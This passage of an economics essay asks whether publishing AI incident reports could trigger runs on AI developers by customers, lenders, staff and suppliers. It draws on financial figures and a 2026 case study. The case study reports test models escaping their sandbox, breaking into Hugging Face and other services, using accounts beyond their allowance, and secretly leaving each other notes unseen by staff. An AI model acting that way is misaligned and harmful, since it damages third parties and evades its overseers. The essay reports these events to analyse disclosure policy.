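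News can also be a public signal within a small group and stay secret from everyone else. Loan agreements often require a borrower to tell its lenders about events that could seriously damage its business. If five banks lend to Aldwick under one agreement, each receives the same notice and knows that the other four have it. Those five banks are the relevant public for a run by lenders, as a firm's other lenders were in Argentina.

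### What changes when a developer sells shares

Securities law can force a developer to tell investors about an incident even if its report to the state is confidential. Anthropic already has such duties because it has a prospectus, and American law makes a company liable if its prospectus misstates or omits something material. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which also develop AI models, already have them too, and OpenAI would if it sold shares or bonds to the public. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so an incident can be material without causing deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

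In 2023 the SEC, which regulates American securities markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material. The rule covers unauthorised events on a company's own computer systems that endanger those systems or the information on them. It might therefore cover a model using passwords it had found to enter a server, even if no outside hacker was involved. If Aldwick were listed, the same intrusion could be too minor to report under SB 53 but still appear in a public filing within days, perhaps before anyone knew the cause.

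Whether an incident is material also depends on how people would react to news of it. An intrusion that did no damage still matters to investors if the news would drive customers away. A developer whose customers tend to leave when others do therefore has more incidents to disclose than one whose customers would stay.

Listed companies don't have to announce every material fact as soon as they learn it, but they can be sued for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. In March 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and decided not to tell the public. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October, and shareholders sued. In 2021 an appeals court allowed their main claims to go ahead, and in 2024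 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle. A lawsuit like that gives a listed developer a much stronger reason to disclose than a $1 million penalty under SB 53.

Under this duty, the listed developers that depend most on their AI models are the most likely to have to publish bad news about them. They are also the developers that a run could most easily bring down. If Aldwick earned all its revenue from one AI model, an intrusion that put its largest contract in doubt would clearly matter to its investors. A similar intrusion at Alphabet might not matter to investors, because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising.

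## Who could run on an AI developer

The first two premises are that people gain from leaving a developer when others leave, and that they have useful information of their own. These premises fit Aldwick's bank much better than the hospital software company.

Nobody has measured the coordination weight r for any group that deals with an AI developer, but we can work out how large it would have to be. Svensson's break-even condition, α = β(2r − 1), rearranges to

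r = ½(1 + α/β)

Publishing a report is worse than silence only if r is above this value.

| Report's typical error, compared with a reader's own | α/β | Publishing is worse than silence if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 4 | never |
| The same | 1 | never |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 3 times as large (Aldwick's report and its customers' tests) | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 10 times as large | 0.01 | 0.505 |

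The table applies to choices people make by degrees, such as how much work to give Aldwick's model. If the choice is all or nothing, it is more useful to ask how likely the others' departure must seem before a person leaves too.

### How many departures a developer could survive

People needn't fear each other's departures if the developer can easily survive them, so the risk of a run depends heavily on the developer's finances. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026. Their revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

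| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| New money from investors, November 2026 | $11 billion | $81 billion |
| Commitments to buy computing power and equipment | about $665 billion (March 2026) | $630 billion to $800 billion |

Adjusted results leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares. With those included, Anthropic lost $567 million. The figures for new funding come from Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's commitments comes from a less authoritative source, Vested Finance's *OpenAI's $665 billion commitment*, a post on an investors' forum. For Anthropic, the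 lower figure is from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* by Tully (2026), who adds up seven contracts and finds that 70 per cent of their value, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes it whether or not it has customers to use the computers.

If half of Anthropic's revenue disappeared overnight and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter. The $131 billion it held in the summer and the $81 billion from its share sale would cover that loss for more than five years. But its costs will rise as the contracts take effect. If it had to pay the $441 billion evenly over five years, it would owe $22 billion a quarter, and half its present revenue would cover less than $9 billion of that. The cash would then last just under four years, not counting salaries or any other costs. Even so, customers who saw half the others leave would have a long time to decide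 what to do.

OpenAI has less financial slack. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Its target for spending on computing power also rose by $256 billion between February and July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). OpenAI can sustain this spending only while investors keep funding it.

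### Business customers

Aldwick is much smaller than either company. Suppose it has $120 million in the bank, takes in $100 million a month, and spends $90 million a month, mostly under contracts it can't cancel.

| Customers who leave today | Aldwick's monthly loss | Time until the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | it doesn't |
| 20% | $10 million | 12 months |
| 40% | $30 million | 4 months |
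| 70% | $60 million | 2 months |
| 100% | $90 million | 40 days |

The hospital software company needs about a month to move to a rival. Even if almost every other customer left today, it would have just enough time to follow them. It pays for the model as it goes, so it has no deposit to lose by leaving last. Its main worry is that Aldwick, with less money, would cut back on engineers and stop improving the model.

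If some customers left, the service might even improve for the rest for a while. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says Anthropic has to limit usage or delay new customers when it runs short of computers. If Aldwick has the same problem, each customer who leaves frees computers for the others, which gives them a reason to stay. This makes customers' choices partly strategic substitutes and a run less likely.

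But a shortage of computers could also create a queue at the rival. If the rival can take only a few of Aldwick's customers, the first to move get in and the rest have to wait. OpenAI, for example, stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid service, on 14 November 2023 because it couldn't keep up with demand. When places are limited like this, a customer who expects others to leave Aldwick has a reason to leave first. Both effects weaken when computers are plentiful, and The Information has recently reported unsold servers and falling rental rates.

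Three days after OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, leaving customers unsure whether the company would survive. The Information reported that more than a hundred of them contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Others approached Google, Microsoft and Cohere, a Canadian developer. Altman returned within five days, and he said later that month that OpenAI hadn't lost a single customer. Customers seem to have explored alternatives without switching, as the figures for Aldwick would lead us to expect, though some might have left if the crisis had lasted longer.

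In June 2026 some of Anthropic's customers involuntarily lost access to their models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to exclude only foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026). Its other models kept working. The government then lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

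More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government to ask for the models back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Customers who are about to leave a supplier don't usually lobby for it. Some businesses did turn to coding models with downloadable weights as a second source, according to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026), but there seems to be no public count of customers who left Anthropic. The company's revenue still grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, after 144 per cent in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competing models and customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models.

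This was an easy test of customers' loyalty. The research firms Gartner and Forrester both point out that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies had come to depend on it. Customers also had no reason to fear each other's departures, since the models were off whether or not anyone left.

Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies not to rely on a single developer and to test a fallback before they need it. Having a fallback could make runs more or less likely. Suppose a planned move would cost the hospital software company $200,000, while losing Aldwick's model overnight would cost it $1 million. The company should move if it thinks the chance of a sudden loss is above 20 per cent. A fallback that cuts the cost of a sudden loss to $250,000 raises that threshold to 80 per cent. But if the same fallback also cuts the cost of a planned move to $50,000, the threshold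 returns to 20 per cent. Customers would then leave as readily as before, though a run would do them much less damage.

The hospital software company's tests measure how well the model schedules nurses more precisely than Aldwick's report does, so publication could be worse than silence, but only if r were above 0.56. An r that high would mean the company cares more about matching other customers' use of Aldwick than about whether the model works. That might be true of a company whose product has to connect to those customers' products, but it is hard to see why it would be true of most companies.

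A company's own tests can reveal very little about rare and dangerous behaviour. Suppose the model misuses passwords once in a million tasks. A company that has run 10,000 tasks had about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this happen. If Aldwick can monitor 100 million tasks across all its customers, it should find about a hundred cases. The developer's report may well be a better signal of catastrophic risk than the company's tests. If so, Svensson's condition implies that publishing the report is better than silence, whatever the value of r.

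The exception is a very rough early report. If customers' guesses about the danger are typically off by 30 points, Aldwick's report helps them, because its typical error is only 15 points. A report filed within 72 hours might be off by 45 points, and if r were above 0.72, publishing it would be worse than publishing nothing.

### Individual users

Someone who pays for a chatbot can cancel in a few minutes, usually without asking anyone. Among the ChatGPT users covered by *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 32 per cent pay for the service, and 79 per cent of those pay for it themselves. These individual subscribers can leave faster than any other group, but they also have the least reason to worry if others leave first, because ChatGPT will still answer their questions just as well.

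In early 2026 many people left ChatGPT at about the same time. A boycott called QuitGPT began at the start of February, and Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reports the organisers' unverified claim that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel subscriptions costing $20 a month. On 28 February OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, which Anthropic had refused. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app that day at almost four times the previous day's rate.

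App use changed much less. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and 5 per cent on the Sunday, but were only 2 per cent below the previous week, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Website visits were 17 per cent below the previous week, which suggests a larger reaction.

Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that Claude's share of daily users among seven leading apps rose from about 4 per cent in February to 10 per cent in March. ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7 per cent, its fourth monthly fall in a row, so the decline had started before the Pentagon deal. The shift towards Claude then weakened somewhat. TechRadar (2026) reports that Claude's share of the visits chatbots send to other websites fell from 2.91 per cent in March to 2.66 per cent in April.

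A boycott involves strategic complements, because it is more likely to change a company's policy if more people join. But those who joined weren't trying to get out before ChatGPT failed, and it was in little danger of failing. If all 700,000 people had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $42 million a quarter, which is 0.4 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter. Its revenue grew in both quarters after the boycott.

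These users were also objecting to a contract, which they could judge without private information. The same would be true of most individual users who read Aldwick's incident report. They know whether the model is useful to them, but they have almost no evidence about why it took the passwords. Because they have so little private information to neglect, the report would make them better off even if r were high. They might still leave for poor reasons, but the Morris–Shin model wouldn't explain it.

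### Lenders and investors

Aldwick's bank is in a position much like a depositor's. Suppose it has lent $100 million, and the loan falls due in six weeks, before those of the other lenders. If the bank refuses to renew, it gets its $100 million back. If it renews and Aldwick survives, it gets $110 million. But if it renews and the other lenders later refuse, Aldwick fails and the bank recovers $40 million. With p as the chance that the others refuse, renewing is worth

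110(1 − p) + 40p = 110 − 70p

This is more than 100 only if p, the chance that the other banks refuse, is below one in seven. A bank that thinks Aldwick is perfectly sound should still refuse if it puts that chance at 15 per cent. Lenders earn a little when things go well and lose a lot when they don't, so even a small doubt about each other can make them refuse. American courts can sometimes take back payments a company made in the 90 days before it went bankrupt, which removes some of the advantage of being repaid first.

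OpenAI and Anthropic have little debt of this kind. In November 2025 OpenAI had almost none and hadn't used its $4 billion bank credit line, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). Vested Finance reports that it had no debt at the end of March 2026. Anthropic arranged a $2.5 billion credit line in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Billions of Dollars in New Credit Amid IPO Preparations*. AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic was about to increase the credit line to $15 billion.

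A credit line protects a borrower better than a short-term loan, because the banks have promised to lend until a fixed date. Until then, the borrower can draw the money even after bad news, as many American companies did in March 2020. The banks can refuse only if the borrower has broken the terms. Anthropic also has a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power and lasts until 30 months after Anthropic's share listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It would therefore expire in the spring of 2029.

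Shareholders can't ask a company for their money back. Once the shares are listed, they can sell them to someone else in seconds, but the company loses no cash. Investors put pressure on a developer mainly by refusing to provide more money. An investor who joins a funding round that others avoid may be paying for a few more months of losses, so each has good reason to wait for the others. OpenAI is exposed to this because the $11 billion it raised in November would cover only about three months of spending at this year's rate. Investors have shown no sign of hesitating so far, and valued the company at $1.25 trillion in that round, up from the $852 billion that Fortune (2026) reported in June.

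Lenders know a good deal about a developer's finances, but those who share a loan agreement all receive the same accounts, so each adds only its own judgement. They know less than Aldwick's engineers about whether the model will misuse passwords again, so a report on the cause should help them whatever r is. But a bank's judgement of whether Aldwick can repay may be much better than anything in an incident report, and publication would then do harm even if r were only a little above one half. An r above one half is easier to imagine for lenders than for any other group. The Argentine banks that cut credit before learning anything new show that lenders react to each other, but not that r is above one half.

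### Staff

OpenAI's employees came closer to a run in November 2023 than its customers did. When the board fired Sam Altman, it said only that he had not been consistently candid with it, so almost everyone was reacting to a public announcement that explained very little. By Monday 20 November, more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, and the number soon passed 700. Microsoft had said it would have jobs for all of them.

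Each signature gave the remaining employees more reason to sign. OpenAI would be worth little without its staff, and a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion was already in doubt. Signing also became safer as more people signed, since the board could hardly dismiss 700 people. Employees usually have reason to hurry because other laboratories have a limited number of jobs, but Microsoft's offer removed that reason.

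The employees' letter threatened that they would leave unless a condition was met, and nobody had to leave because most of the board gave way. Depositors in a queue can't negotiate like that, because they don't know each other and each wants only to be paid. Employees work together and can talk, so they may be able to use the threat of a run to fix whatever is frightening them. At Aldwick, they might refuse to stay unless the company paid for better monitoring.

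The researcher on Aldwick's safety team has a more practical reason to watch whether colleagues leave. If the people who maintain the monitoring go, the next intrusion may go unnoticed for a week instead of two days. Their departure would make Aldwick less safe as well as poorer, so the fundamentals would worsen as people left. The researcher can leave within weeks, and the other laboratory's offer won't stay open forever.

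However, the researcher would still own Aldwick shares after resigning. Employees who resign normally keep the shares they have already earned, and may have no way to sell them while the company is private. Anthropic's employees could sell 10 per cent of theirs on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina 2026). Staff who have sold some of their shares lose less if they stay and the company fails, but they can also better afford to resign.

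Safety staff have better private information than any other group, and they may learn nothing new about the incident from Aldwick's report. If the report is a tenth as precise as a researcher's own knowledge, an r of just over one half would be enough for it to do harm. But a researcher who knows that a badly configured server caused the incident is unlikely to disregard that because a newspaper's account is vague. The report is more likely to affect researchers as the Argentine announcement affected banks, because they learn from it what everyone else now knows. Outsiders can't inspect Aldwick's monitoring, but they can see when the person in charge of it leaves, and they may learn more from that than from the report.

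### Suppliers of computing power

The companies that rent computers to Aldwick have the largest sums at stake and are the slowest to leave. A non-cancellable contract usually binds the supplier too, and a supplier that left would give up years of payments. It would also have to find another tenant for its data centre, which is easy during a shortage and harder when rental rates are falling.

Some contracts are easier to end. SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have less capacity to sell but also $15 billion a year less to pay, so the risk to its other suppliers might rise or fall. Amazon has a further reason to stay, because it has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up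 to $25 billion more. If other suppliers left, Amazon might do best to protect its investment by supplying more computers.

Suppliers can see how heavily a developer uses the machines, so they may notice customers leaving before the developer's banks do. This gives them good private information about demand, much better than they could get from an incident report. But they have no special knowledge of what the model does on those machines, so the report is probably their best signal of that. For Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, r could well be negative.

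The companies that lend to these suppliers look more like depositors. *The Irish Times* reported that by November 2025 OpenAI's partners and their lenders had taken on about $100 billion of debt to build what OpenAI had ordered. In April 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's finance chief had warned that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts unless it grew faster, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Bad news about OpenAI could therefore make it harder for a data-centre company to borrow, even if OpenAI owed the banks nothing.

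Oracle, one of the largest of these partners, has tried to remove that risk. It sold shares and bonds in November 2026 and then announced that it had all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). A smaller company that had built a data centre for Aldwick with a one-year loan would still be exposed, because its lenders would decide each year whether to renew, and they would probably know little about Aldwick beyond what they read in the news.

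## What followed the AI incidents disclosed in 2026

No law yet makes individual incident reports public, so the closest thing to a test of the argument is what happened when AI developers voluntarily published bad news. The main case began in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Reuters, Bloomberg and Fortune covered the story, so OpenAI's customers could assume that other customers had heard it.

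### Six weeks of bad news

The two companies disclosed what happened in stages. The table is based on the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) and adds OpenAI's other announcements from July and August.

| Date | Who spoke | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken into part of its systems |
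| 20 July | OpenAI | In a separate incident, another unreleased model had left its test environment |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models had broken into Hugging Face |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A technical account dated the attack to 9–13 July |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also used accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | Two OpenAI employees, at a security conference | The models had worked together for months, leaving each other notes that staff didn't know about |
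| 7 August | OpenAI | It couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI | It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs were still on hold |
| Week of 24 August | OpenAI | The full account of the incident |

The first account (OpenAI, 2026) gave customers reason to worry. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that same month, and "an even more capable pre-release model", both with some of their usual refusals reduced for the test. A week later, OpenAI explained that the second model was a research prototype that it had never meant to sell and had since deactivated. The same update also revealed the four other services. When reporters asked Sam Altman the next day whether there could be more, he said, "There could be, yeah."

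Early reports also caused trouble for a third party, the cloud company Modal Labs. On 28 July Reuters reported that the models had got into Modal's systems. A day later Hugging Face amended its own account to say that Modal's infrastructure was sound and that the models had used only something a customer was running on it.

The details that emerged in August made the story worse. A video of the conference talk spread quickly. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many viewers found it more unsettling than they had expected, though others praised OpenAI for its candour. The warning about Astra came two days after the talk and was first reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Customers therefore received several pieces of bad public news in quick succession, any of which could have set off a wave of departures.

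### A disclosure that no law required

California indicated that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody had died or been injured, which left only the category for models that deceive their developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the outcome to the law's exclusion of safety tests. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) are less sure that the exclusion applies, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. They think the hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

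The law therefore did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of their models' involvement on the weekend of 18 July. If so, OpenAI published its disclosure within about three days, while SB 53 allows 15 days for a confidential report.

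### Most customers stayed

Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares or published accounts at the time, so analysts relied on other companies' records of spending. The most useful records come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software to American businesses and counts how many of them pay each AI developer. The figures below combine data from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and from Kharazian's (2026) *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The June and September figures are calculated from the monthly changes.

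| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's share of business customers rose by 0.09 percentage points in August, down from 0.23 in July. The slowdown was equivalent to about one in 280 of its customers, whereas losing a tenth of them would have reduced its share to about 36 per cent. Anthropic's growth slowed by more, even though it had just insisted, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that its own safety measures were good enough to continue without a pause. In September, after the full account came out, OpenAI gained more customers than in July and August combined.

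Businesses didn't shun the model that OpenAI had named, either. In Ramp's July figures, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23 per cent of what businesses spent on OpenAI's models, and it brought in more money than Anthropic's Fable 5. Many companies also still relied on OpenAI for agents, the kind of AI system that had caused the trouble. In an August survey by the technology site VentureBeat, 53 of 162 companies named OpenAI as the main platform on which they build agents, ahead of Google with 39 and Anthropic with 18. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) doesn't compare these figures with any from before July, so some companies may have switched away from OpenAI.

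A count of customers can hide the loss of the largest ones. Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses supply 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If half of that 1 per cent had stopped paying OpenAI, the share in the table would have fallen by at most half a percentage point, while its revenue from businesses might have fallen by 40 per cent. Spending per employee among the heaviest users fell by 9.7 per cent in August, but that figure covers all AI developers, and Ramp attributes the fall to summer holidays, price cuts and companies steering staff towards cheaper models. The best evidence that OpenAI did not lose many of its largest customers is its revenue, which grew to $10 billion in the third quarter.

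### Investors, suppliers and staff

OpenAI's investors don't seem to have been alarmed either. In November they valued the company at 47 per cent more than the figure reported in June, though the valuation might have been higher without the incident.

Lenders' behaviour can't show whether the incidents caused a run on OpenAI, because the company had no debt at the end of March. Its partners' shares are more informative, since they do fall on bad news about OpenAI. In April 2026, after a report that the company had missed its targets for sales and new users, SoftBank's shares fell by 11.9 per cent, CoreWeave's by 7.1 per cent and Oracle's by 6.5 per cent, according to Inshorts' *Multiple tech firms see selloff as OpenAI misses its own goals*. Forlini's article on the crisis discusses at length how the Hugging Face incident was harming OpenAI and might affect its planned share sale, but doesn't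 mention a fall in its partners' shares. This is only weak evidence that they didn't fall, since the article doesn't compare prices before and after the incident.

One supplier's shares did fall. OpenAI's first account mentioned a flaw in another company's software without naming the company. Mark Cash, a financial analyst, guessed that it was JFrog, and JFrog's shares fell 7.95 per cent on 22 July. Asuncion (2026), in *JFrog Stock Fell 8% in a Day*, attributes the fall to the uncertainty, but another analyst had downgraded the shares the day before, and they are volatile anyway, having risen almost 24 per cent in one day in May. OpenAI confirmed on 28 July that the company was JFrog. Leaving a company's name out of a report gives it little protection if readers can identify it, and a wrong guess would have hurt a company uninvolved in the incident.

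There is less evidence about staff. A former OpenAI employee told Forlini that his friends at the company had become tight-lipped, as they tend to in a crisis. This suggests that OpenAI feared leaks, but it doesn't show whether anyone wanted to leave. Testing for a run would require comparing resignations before and after the disclosure, preferably on the teams that knew most about the incident.

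The clearest costs came from dealing with the incident itself. OpenAI used 3 million hours of computer time to investigate it, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. Even the higher figure is 0.15 per cent of a quarter's revenue. The new safeguards will probably cost far more, since they add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI would have needed to investigate and repair its systems even if the public had never found out, so these costs are not a reason to avoid publishing incident reports.

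### Politicians reacted faster than customers

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as a reason, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. In a later interview posted by his office, Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year because of the hacks.

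A political response to an incident can matter more to customers than the incident itself. They had already lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a government order. A customer who expects an incident to lead to another such order has a reason to leave early, whatever other customers do. If many customers expect this, they may all leave at once, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from a run, even though no customer left because others were leaving.

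On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company. Kimura said such rules would burden smaller rivals and could create a "moat" around OpenAI, but he also thought the protections might be needed. The request suggests that OpenAI didn't expect tougher safety rules to drive its customers away, but it didn't ask for public incident reports.

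### The model that OpenAI held back

*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported at the end of September that OpenAI had called off the release because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Nobody outside the company had been harmed, and customers couldn't stop using the model because it had never been on sale. But they might worry that OpenAI's other models had similar faults, or be reassured that the company was willing to hold back a faulty one.

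In October, the share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6 per cent while its rivals grew. The share paying any AI developer rose by one percentage point, to 56.8 per cent. At the same growth rate, OpenAI would have ended the month with about 2 per cent more business customers. The safety news might explain some of that gap, but so might OpenAI's lack of a new model to sell, or the rapid growth of SpaceXAI, whose share rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent. Businesses also spent 2.1 per cent more on OpenAI's models than in September, compared with 0.5 per cent more on Anthropic's, and such an increase would be unusual if customers were running from OpenAI.

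### What share prices do after cyberattacks

Ordinary cyberattacks provide a larger sample. Economists study them with event studies, which compare a company's share price after some news with the price predicted from the rest of the market's movements. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found that companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their value within two days of announcing a breach. Firms that sold security products gained 1.4 per cent, so investors moved some of their money to companies that stood to benefit.

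Investors' reactions seem to depend on how the news comes out. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and others later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month when a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month when outsiders discovered one. Voluntary disclosure does not account for the whole gap, because companies tend to withhold news of the more serious attacks. The study also predates the SEC's 2023 rule on material cybersecurity incidents, which gives listed companies less freedom to choose whether to disclose.

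These falls are small compared with a bank run, and they measure something different, since a share price can fall simply because repairs and lawsuits will be expensive. In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, Kamiya and colleagues (2021) come closer to measuring customers' reactions, finding that sales growth slowed at large companies and retailers after attackers took customers' financial information. Those customers had a good reason to leave even if everyone else stayed, so the slowdown may not have involved coordination.

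### Why a healthy developer is a weak test

Developers that disclose incidents voluntarily are probably those that expect to survive the disclosure. When KQED reported on the incident in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had disclosed nothing similar, though KQED points out that this doesn't mean nothing had happened. A developer that was short of cash and feared its customers' reaction would have had more reason to keep quiet.

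OpenAI's customers also had few safer developers to switch to. Anthropic searched its own records after the break-in and found three similar cases, and Entrepreneur reports that Meta disclosed incidents too. If every developer has had the same kind of accident, the news gives customers little reason to prefer one to another. OpenAI might have lost more customers if its rivals had searched and found nothing.

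The absence of a run after OpenAI's disclosures is weak evidence against the argument, mainly because OpenAI was a growing company that investors were eager to fund. In the global game, a report almost never starts a run on a developer that sound. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the argument applies to AI developers. Suppose also that OpenAI's disclosures had a 2 per cent chance of causing a run if it applies, and no chance otherwise. Seeing no run should then lower that person's confidence in the argument to 49.5 per cent. If the same disclosures had come from a developer with two months' cash, and the chance of a run under the argument had been 50 per cent, seeing no run would have lowered it to 33 per cent.

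## How reporting rules could limit needless departures

The fifth premise is that the departures caused by public reports do more harm than the reports do good. The 2002 model can't settle this, because its measure of welfare counts only the people in the game. It would count the mistakes of Aldwick's customers as a loss if they overreacted to a report, but would leave out the benefit to patients if the report led the hospital software company to catch a fault before a ward ran short of nurses.

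Outsiders can have a lot at stake. Hugging Face had no part in the OpenAI test during which models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it couldn't have protected itself by changing suppliers.

Suppose, for a rough calculation, that Aldwick has 500 business customers, each of which would spend $200,000 on moving to a rival, and that its failure would cost lenders, shareholders and staff another $300 million. A panic run would then cost $400 million. In the global game, a hurried report had about a 15 per cent chance of starting a run on a developer whose condition was 60, so publishing it would cost $60 million on average. To be worthwhile, publication would have to lower the chance of a billion-dollar accident by six percentage points. If the chance of a run were only 1 per cent, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough. The reduction should be measured against confidential reporting,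 since a regulator who reads a confidential report can also tell Aldwick to fix the fault.

### The threat of leaving

Departures can also do some good. In *The Role of Demandable Debt in Structuring Optimal Banking Arrangements* (1991), Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn model a banker who knows more than the depositors and may steal their money. Some depositors pay to monitor the banker and withdraw if they see trouble, which forces the bank to close while it still has something left. The bank pays depositors in order of arrival, which rewards those who monitor because they withdraw first. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the same rule only makes a sound bank fragile.

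The threat of losing customers could influence Aldwick too. Suppose better monitoring would cost it $12 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10 to 4 per cent. If customers would never hear of an incident, Aldwick saves money by not buying the monitoring. If they would hear of it and withdraw more than $200 million of business, the monitoring pays for itself.

The threat of losing customers encourages developers to be careful only if customers punish carelessness. A panic that hits careful and careless developers alike gives neither a reason to improve. Publishing incident reports also removes the early warning that some customers get by testing a model themselves. A hospital software company may pay engineers to test the model, but once the report is in the newspapers, customers who tested nothing can leave just as fast.

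Losing money may also make a developer less safe. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable American airlines, particularly smaller ones, had more accidents. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that workers suffered more injuries at companies with more debt, and that injuries rose when a company's cash flow fell. Nobody has published a similar study of AI developers, but a developer could cut safety staff and monitoring without customers noticing for months.

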